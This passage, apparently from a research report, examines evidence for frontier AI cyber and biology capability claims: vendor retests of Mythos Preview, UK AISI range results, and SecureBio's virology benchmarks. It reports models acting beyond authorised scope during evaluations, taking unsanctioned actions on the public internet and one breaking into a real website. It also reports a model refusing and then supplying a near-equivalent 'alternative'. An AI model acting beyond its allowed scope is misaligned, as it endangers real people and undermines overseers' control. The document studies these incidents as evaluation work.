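| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (cryptography library) | Partial | Partial |

Vidoc calls a run "partial" if it was informative but did not reproduce the flaw. In the best wolfSSL run, for example, the model identified a missing check in the right place but got its purpose wrong. The post's title is therefore accurate for three of the five examples with Opus 4.6 and two with GPT-5.4. Vidoc also lists two Botan flaws under one result, although it says it has good evidence for only one of them.

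Vidoc's models got less help than AISLE's. Vidoc told the model which file to examine, but the model divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent studied each piece and could also read the rest of the code. In a real search, someone or something also has to pick the file. Vidoc reports a cost of up to $30 per file, and the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files. Checking them all at that price would cost about $1 million, though most files would presumably cost less. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms its agents raised. They examined 42 pieces of the FreeBSD file alone, and the published flaw was in one of them.

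### Whether being shown the code counts as finding the flaw

The main objection to both tests is that much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested this in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models either the whole file or just the faulty function, and asked them simply to find the vulnerability. It ran each model eight times on each of the two flaws, one in FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD.

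None of the 80 whole-file runs produced a fully correct answer. The models did much better when given only the function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all recognised what the FreeBSD flaw was in every run, although Gemini missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. Semgrep also objects that AISLE's prompts described how the flaws worked. The hints that AISLE acknowledges are milder, but a suggestion to consider wraparound points directly to the OpenBSD flaw.

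Semgrep's results are weak evidence that public models can't find these flaws in a whole file. GPT-5.4 got the FreeBSD flaw partly right in two of Semgrep's eight runs, but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs, which started from the same file. The most likely reason is that Vidoc's harness made the model go through the file piece by piece. Semgrep's grading was also strict. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but got no credit for a main finding because it had named a different bug first. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw in a search that took a thousand runs. Another model's zero successes in eight runs are hard to interpret without knowing how often Mythos Preview succeeds when given the file.

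AISLE replied that any well-designed system narrows down the code before asking a model to judge it. Anthropic's system does this too, by having the model rank files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. To show that cheap models could work without hand-picked code, AISLE built a simple scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. For every file, a cheap model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where untrusted data enters. The scanner then sends a second request to look for flaws, and uses several more rounds to try to reject any it found.

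AISLE first tried the scanner on the complete FreeBSD file, which is 1,653 lines long. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. That answers much of the objection for this one flaw. But AISLE wrote the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw, and tuned its prompts to memory errors, which include this flaw. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner, and expects it to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found by other means.

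AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, with one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of candidates passed the scanner's checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old, for which AISLE published a hash commitment, as Anthropic had done for its own finds. These bugs are better evidence than finding a known flaw again, because nobody knew about them in advance. All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100. But it doesn't show whether the published FreeBSD flaw would have ranked high enough in such a scan for anyone to review it.

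#### An independent retest

In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar repeated part of this work with two open-weight models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. The researcher ran AISLE's scanner over about 50 files, including the one with the FreeBSD flaw, and at first both models seemed to miss the flaw. Google's Gemma 4 31B described a length check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw, but only one of its three review rounds accepted the finding, so the scanner dropped it.

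Both misses were largely bad luck, so a single run would have given the wrong impression of either model. When clearbluejar reran Gemma on the faulty file, the model found the flaw in all 17 runs. With GPT-OSS-20b, the finding passed review in 11 of 14 further attempts.

False alarms were harder to fix. The scanner's first run with Gemma produced 30 findings, and clearbluejar read them all. Only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the published flaw. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to 5. It also kept the published flaw in all five tries, but clearbluejar had to supply that finding separately because the first run had missed it. So neither of the two full runs narrowed 50 files to a short list that included the flaw.

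#### Commercial interests

Everyone in this dispute has something to sell. AISLE sells a security system that can use any company's models, and its conclusion that the system matters more than the model helps sell it. Vidoc argues that public models are good enough but that security teams need better tools around them, and it recommends its own. Semgrep sells code scanning and says it welcomed its finding that models do better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code. And clearbluejar teaches a course on the method.

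Anthropic sells access to its models, so it gains if customers believe nobody else has a comparable model. It may also have had a commercial reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

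The smaller parties have interests too, but a sceptical reader can check their claims more easily than Anthropic's, because most of Anthropic's April evidence was still secret. AISLE published its transcripts and its scanner, and clearbluejar published the code and the results of each run, so anyone can repeat those tests for a few dollars.

### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Finding a flaw means recognising that a piece of code can go wrong. To exploit it, an attacker has to make the code go wrong in a useful way, despite defences meant to prevent this, and often has to combine several flaws. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting flaws.

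The substitute tests tested only the first claim. Vidoc did not try to build the FreeBSD attack, and neither Semgrep nor clearbluejar asked its models to build an attack. AISLE asked its models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got some plausible answers, but never ran any of them. It also told the models that the attack could deliver only a limited amount of data at once. Several proposed ways around this limit, but none proposed the one Mythos Preview had used. Fort thinks this kind of inventive step is what really sets Mythos Preview apart.

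Anthropic's figure of 181 Firefox exploits counts exploits of flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, so Vidoc's discovery that Opus 4.6 can find serious flaws is compatible with Anthropic's claim. The Decoder's headline goes well beyond what either AISLE or Vidoc tested. The two firms did show that models already on the market could find at least some of the published flaws.

### Reports from people with access

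A better test would run Mythos Preview and an older model in the same harness on the same code. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closest. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of internet traffic, used Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its own repositories for bugs and ran other leading models in the same harness. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs. They often described a bug well and explained why it mattered, but stopped without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack, then write and run code to prove the attack worked.

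Cloudflare also found fewer vague or speculative reports in Mythos Preview's output, so its staff needed less time to decide what to fix. Cloudflare gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large either difference was. Even people with access may struggle to repeat a result exactly. Mythos Preview once refused to research a project, then agreed after Cloudflare made an unrelated change to the project's environment.

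Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the model with finding 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its engineers examined and fixed the bugs themselves, and they made a dozen of the reports public early. This is strong outside confirmation that the model found many real flaws in a heavily tested program.

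Mozilla's account is weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found the Firefox bugs. Mozilla had already built its harness around Opus 4.6, which found what Mozilla calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla says every part of the process improved when it switched to Mythos Preview, but it was also expanding the effort at the time, and over 100 people contributed code. It doesn't report what Opus 4.6 would have found in the same files for the same money. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla also generally doesn't build exploits, and it assumes that certain kinds of crash could be exploitable with enough effort, so its 180 high ratings don't mean 180 working attacks.

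The most sceptical account came from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. Stenberg signed up for access to Mythos Preview but never got it. Someone with access ran the scan instead and sent a report on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on the blog daniel.haxx.se. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability.

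Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities. But Stenberg acknowledges that those tools were used first, when there were easier bugs to find. Curl is also one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world.

The scan found almost nothing, but later events make it less likely that there was little left to find. Stenberg's post prompted many new reports, according to AISLE (2026), and curl's next release in June fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, six of them reported by AISLE. Most of those flaws were probably already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. The later finds don't prove that another model is better, because they came from many people with unknown budgets, while the Mythos result came from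 one scan.

### Epoch AI's synthesis

By June there was enough public evidence for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

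Epoch AI calls this a clear advance in exploitation, which fits Cloudflare's experience. The size of the lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain, because the two models' intervals overlap. Some of the data also comes from the developers. For example, Epoch AI based the 100% score on one of Anthropic's own benchmarks on Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested.

The analysis also cleared up a disagreement over reports that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Some of the results behind those reports came from an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on several older benchmarks were also so close to the maximum that they could hardly separate the two models.

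Epoch AI had no good benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so it looked at published vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very capable at discovery but that its predecessors were already good, and that its advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

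### Later tests

As more people gained access to Mythos models, some tests could use Mythos itself instead of a substitute. In August, Semgrep tested Mythos inside Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, on a type of flaw that lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, by Evans, Paxton-Fear and colleagues, reports that it found 20 of 144 known flaws, or 13.9%, which put it 15th of 17 setups. The best, Claude Opus 5, found 38.2%. Mythos did better at avoiding false alarms, with 80% of its reports correct, but the open-weight model GLM 5.2 beat it on both measures.

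The comparison was uneven because Semgrep graded Mythos with an AI judge and the other models with fixed rules, and because the test counted only one kind of flaw while Claude Security looks for many. The result is a reason to doubt that Mythos leads at every kind of discovery, but it measures Claude Security as much as the model, and it does not measure the ability to develop exploits.

On 24 August Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl's code and that OpenAI's Codex Security had also found nothing. AISLE then ran its own system and filed 29 reports. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that curl's team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Stenberg had posted the earlier results before AISLE began, so nobody could have adjusted the baseline afterwards, and curl's maintainers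 rather than AISLE judged the reports.

Still, this was a comparison between services with unknown budgets. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, and attributes this partly to the skilled people behind the tool. AISLE's staff also contribute code to curl, so Stenberg knows their work far better than Anthropic's.

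In November curl's maintainers assessed a much larger batch of Anthropic's findings, 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a free service they had enrolled in. According to *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), the service uses Mythos and other Claude models. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five of the vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 findings as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

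About 91% of the curl reports described a real problem, close to the 94.2% confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 11% described something that curl's team considered a vulnerability. The samples differ, since OSS Scanner leaves validation to the maintainers, according to VulnCheck. Curl had also recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg didn't know which model had produced the reports, so the reports can't establish how good Mythos is. He calls them high in quality but "way too eager" to describe bugs as vulnerabilities, and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

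## The UK AI Security Institute's tests on private cyber ranges

Most groups that tried to repeat the Mythos findings didn't have access to the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, got Mythos Preview from Anthropic and ran it on its own private tasks. Tests on separate tasks can't confirm any particular flaw that Anthropic reported, but AISI had no rival product to sell.

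### Capture-the-flag tasks and ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Marking needs no judge, because the model either returns the right text or doesn't. AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides the 70 into 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience.

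A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into one attack. The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI counts the steps completed, so a run that stalls halfway still provides some information. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

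### The results for Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared in April 2026, soon after Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

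Mythos Preview did not solve the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The gap between the two checkpoints fits Epoch AI's explanation of why some reports had put the model level with GPT-5.5.

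AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 also changed. At the end of April it reported that the model had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted at the time. The May post gave the figure as 3 of 10 without explaining the change. On expert-level flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts Mythos Preview at 68.6% in that comparison, although AISI had earlier reported 73%. GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead is smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview's two scores, so it is a poor basis for ranking the models.

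### What ten attempts can establish

If AISI's records are accurate, Mythos Preview's completion of The Last Ones shows that the model can finish it. How reliably it can do so is a magnitude claim, and ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain.

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of solving the range on every run. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten runs is then

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

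where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten runs succeed. A model that succeeds half the time would get three or fewer successes with probability (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1,024, or about 17%. So a result of 3 of 10 does not rule out a true rate of 50%.

The usual 95% interval for the true success rate, *p*, excludes values that would make the observed result too unlikely. It runs from about 7%, where the model would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, to about 65%, where it would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer.

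| Model and date of report | Range | Runs solved | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint (April) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

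The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap a good deal. If the checkpoints were equally good, their nine successes in 20 combined runs would still be split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The rise from three successes to six is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint is better, but it probably is, since it also solved a range that the older one had failed to solve.

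Telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence would take about 40 runs of each model. AISI puts the cost of a full-length run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400. Mythos Preview may cost more, and staff time and the period of access also limit an evaluator. Still, this seems a modest price for a much better estimate when deciding whether a model is safe to release. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes its own samples as too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

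### Token budgets

AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges. Raising the token limit tenfold produced the gain of up to 59% cited in OpenAI's playbook. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that all the models failed.

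On its flag tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

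The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. To keep results comparable over time, AISI has usually given models 2.5 million tokens per attempt when estimating their time horizons on flag tasks. At that budget, the leading models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take an expert roughly 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, the estimate was 14 hours. The upward trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

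*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators publish performance as a curve over the token budget instead of a single score. AISI publishes such a curve for The Last Ones. The curve for Mythos Preview was still rising at 100 million tokens, so its April result understates what an attacker who could pay for more tokens could get from the model. However, the models had help, because the test software showed the models whether they had completed the task, as McFadyen and colleagues note.

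### Undefended networks, and a harder range

The April ranges were easier than most real targets in other respects. They had no active defenders and no defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

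A test without defenders doesn't measure evasion, a skill on which models may be improving more slowly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the firm's smaller challenges for simulated network attacks and for finding and exploiting flaws. On those for evasion, it scored 52%, almost the same as the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for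 GPT-6 Astra.

A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, but these results leave far less doubt than 3 of 10 did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model needed a budget that only a government could afford.

Constantin reports that AISI sees its findings as evidence for OpenAI's decision to rate the two models Critical for cybersecurity. This is unusually direct government support for a developer's threshold claim, and it is stronger because AISI had not planted a route through the range. The findings don't confirm the whole definition of Critical, which requires success against many real systems. Zero Energy is one simulated network, and an unplanned route through it need not involve a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

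A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run Kimi, so the private ranges are the main obstacle to reproducing its results.

### Anthropic's claims that AISI did and did not test

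The AISI results support Anthropic's general claim that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at attacking computer systems, and its claim that the model could work through a long attack without human help. AISI described a clear improvement over previous models, based on tasks that Anthropic had not chosen.

But Anthropic's most striking claims were about real software. AISI's flag tasks include some vulnerability research, but only in self-contained systems with known answers. They provide no evidence about the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said the model had found, the share of the model's reports that were false alarms, or its 181 successful attempts at Firefox exploits.

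The tests also did not show whether Anthropic was right to keep the model from general release. GPT-5.5 did nearly as well within weeks, which suggests that any head start for defenders was short. But AISI measured what the models could do with their safeguards lowered, and the decision to release a model also depends on how well its safeguards work and who gets access.

### Trusting a government instead of a company

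Outsiders can't rerun AISI's tests because the ranges are private, and they can't rerun Anthropic's either. A reader who doubts Anthropic must therefore rely on the government's account of its own tests.

AISI publishes enough for a reader to see roughly what it measured. For The Last Ones, it gives the number of steps, machines and network sections, the estimated time a human would need, the token limit, the number of runs, and the spread between the best and worst runs at each budget. It also lists the defences the range lacks. For Zero Energy, it published a technical report. Citing that report, Constantin says that AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. At least one private firm therefore knows how the range works, but it is not an independent critic because it helped build the range.

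OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. AISI meets much of this standard. The checks are the hardest for an outsider to assess, because a mistake in a private range may not be visible in the published score.

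One such mistake came to light only because AISI investigated itself. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in some runs of a range evaluation in July, a faulty prompt led the model to wrongly treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. If the model had given up, an outsider could not have told whether the cause was the faulty prompt or a lack of skill.

Agreement between separate private tests can make up for some of this. AISI and Irregular each ran their own secret tasks with larger budgets, and both found that recent models kept improving. AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it derived from METR's results on software tasks. Two evaluators are unlikely to have the same bug in their ranges, though they could make the same kind of error.

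Unlike the developer, AISI gains nothing from sales of Mythos Preview, and it promptly published results suggesting that a competitor was close behind. But it relies on companies for early access and lowered safeguards, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A security agency might also prefer not to publish some findings.

### CAISI and classified testing

There is more secrecy in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models before and after release under agreements with developers. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which it has since renegotiated, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

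NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The announcement shows that CAISI has had extensive access, but it doesn't list the models, scores or test conditions, so readers can't tell whether CAISI confirmed any developer's claim.

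More of the testing may become classified. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Such a process could make the tests more realistic by using real intelligence about attackers and targets, but the public would see only whatever summary officials chose to release. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and AISI led to concrete improvements in its systems, but outsiders cannot judge from that statement how serious the original problems were.

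### The cost of running such tests safely

In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests run by outside organizations and acted on the public internet. The first was at AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models would have the tools a human attacker has. In the second, at Irregular, a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

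At AISI, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Some actions targeted real people and organisations. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

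Some commentators objected that the models had been told to hack their way to a goal and had simply done so. AISI had released some of its prompts, so outsiders could see what the models had been told. OpenAI and Anthropic had not released prompts for their own incidents. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Bruce Schneier looked at AISI's prompts and agreed that the models had exceeded their authorised scope. AISI also plans to have METR review the incident independently.

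Running these tests now requires a secure environment as well as a model and a set of tasks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how they design tests. It could resume most work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A university group or small non-profit would struggle to do the same alone, which is one argument for shared secure testing facilities.

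OpenAI also said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. Stricter limits would make another incident less likely, but they could make it harder to find out what a model can do. Because of the pause, AISI's highest-risk tests were on hold when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the public did not see the model's Zero Energy results until almost three months later.

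## SecureBio's pre-release biology tests and the supply of experts

Scoring a cyber range test is largely automatic, because the model either takes over the network or doesn't. Biology evaluators can't let a model attempt the harm they are worried about, so most of them ask it difficult questions instead. They need specialists to write the questions and decide which answers are right. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, does much of this work. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), written by SecureBio's executive director and its head of AI, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in system cards or risk frameworks.

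### One week with GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI switched off the outer filter that normally blocks hazardous biology requests. But the checkpoints still had their safety training and could refuse requests on their own, which limited what SecureBio could learn.

SecureBio ran four knowledge tests on the later checkpoint, and OpenAI's system cards give results for two newer models.

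| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | 60.0% | Not in OpenAI's summary |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of special concern | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge held by a handful of experts | 53.2% | 68.3% | 61.6% |

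The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are the best from several configurations, and those for Astra leave out refused questions, so small differences between the columns mean little.

GPT-5.5 set a record on the virology test and scored above every expert who had taken it. It also beat all the experts on the molecular biology and pathogen tests. One expert did better on World Class Bio but had answered only two questions. Comparisons with other models are less clear. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Leaving out refusals inflates a model's score if it refuses the harder questions.

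The agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer task, were less conclusive. ABC-Bench has three tasks, including programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three and outperformed the median expert, but it set no records. The other test, ABLE, follows a protein-design project through nine tasks. GPT-5.5 refused so often that few full attempts remained to analyse.

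The model still gave help in many of these refusals. On ABLE's planning task, it declined in every run, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original request's criteria. A simple count of refusals would have made the model look safer than it was.

Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints. In one exchange, the later checkpoint proposed experiments that largely matched a real study whose results were still unpublished. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until an expert corrected it.

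#### OpenAI's account of the same model

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 mostly matches SecureBio's report. OpenAI repeats that the agentic results were less conclusive and that SecureBio had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. But OpenAI also says the checkpoints had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model, while SecureBio calls their behaviour "consistent with" that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 on a separate test, but SecureBio draws no conclusion from this because GPT-5.4 had its outer filter on. OpenAI may have worked from an earlier draft, but anyone who read only the system card would think better of the safeguards than SecureBio's report justifies.

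GPT-5.5 compared less favorably with human experts in OpenAI's own tests than in SecureBio's. On open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols, all of OpenAI's models scored below an expert baseline of 54%. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.5 also scored below an 80% baseline on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. The 80% baseline uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which is usually better than a typical expert's answer. SecureBio compares models with individual experts, so its baseline is easier to beat.

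CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran its own biology tests on GPT-5.5, including on a checkpoint with reduced refusals. According to OpenAI, CAISI found no broad increase in capabilities relevant to national security compared with a helpful-only version of the older GPT-5. OpenAI gives no scores, so outsiders have only its one-sentence summary of the result.

#### What the week left out

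SecureBio had enough time in one week to ask the model each question at least ten times. But the three scientists talked with the model for a total of 22 hours, less than one working day each, and nobody tested its advice in a laboratory. The checkpoints also differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

The lack of a helpful-only version may have mattered more than the lack of time. SecureBio got one for its next assessment, of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations on 26 June. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the helpful-only version set a record on a test of evading DNA-order screening. The safeguarded version refused to attempt the test.

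### How the virology test works

Virologists, some of them still PhD candidates, wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and reviewed one another's work. Some questions include an image, such as one a virologist might need to interpret in the lab. The test covers methods that could be used for both research and misuse, but SecureBio left out openly hazardous material and general molecular biology.

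The test's all-or-nothing marking makes small differences in knowledge look large. If a question has six statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. An expert who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get it right 0.78⁶, or 23%, of the time. These figures are close to GPT-5.5's score of 52% and the experts' average of 22.1%, so the model's lead on each statement may be much smaller than the final scores suggest.

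The human baseline is also less precise than the model's score, because the experts often answered only some of the questions. If 36 equally good virologists each had a 22% chance of getting any question right and each answered 20 questions, about a quarter of them would score 30% or more by luck. OpenAI's threshold of 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile, could therefore partly reflect luck. GPT-5.5's score is high enough that it still beats most virologists on the test.

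SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points. This is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it presumably describes variation between repeated runs. With a different set of 322 questions of the same kind, the score could easily have been up to 5 points higher or lower. For World Class Bio, which has only 96 questions, the figure is about 10 points.

OpenAI has described the same baselines in different ways. It calls 22.1% the median expert score in its GPT-5.5 card and the mean in its GPT-5.6 card. It also changes the label for the 54% on the protocol test from a "consensus" score to an 80th-percentile score. An outsider would need the individual experts' scores to know which labels are right.

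#### Why the questions stay private

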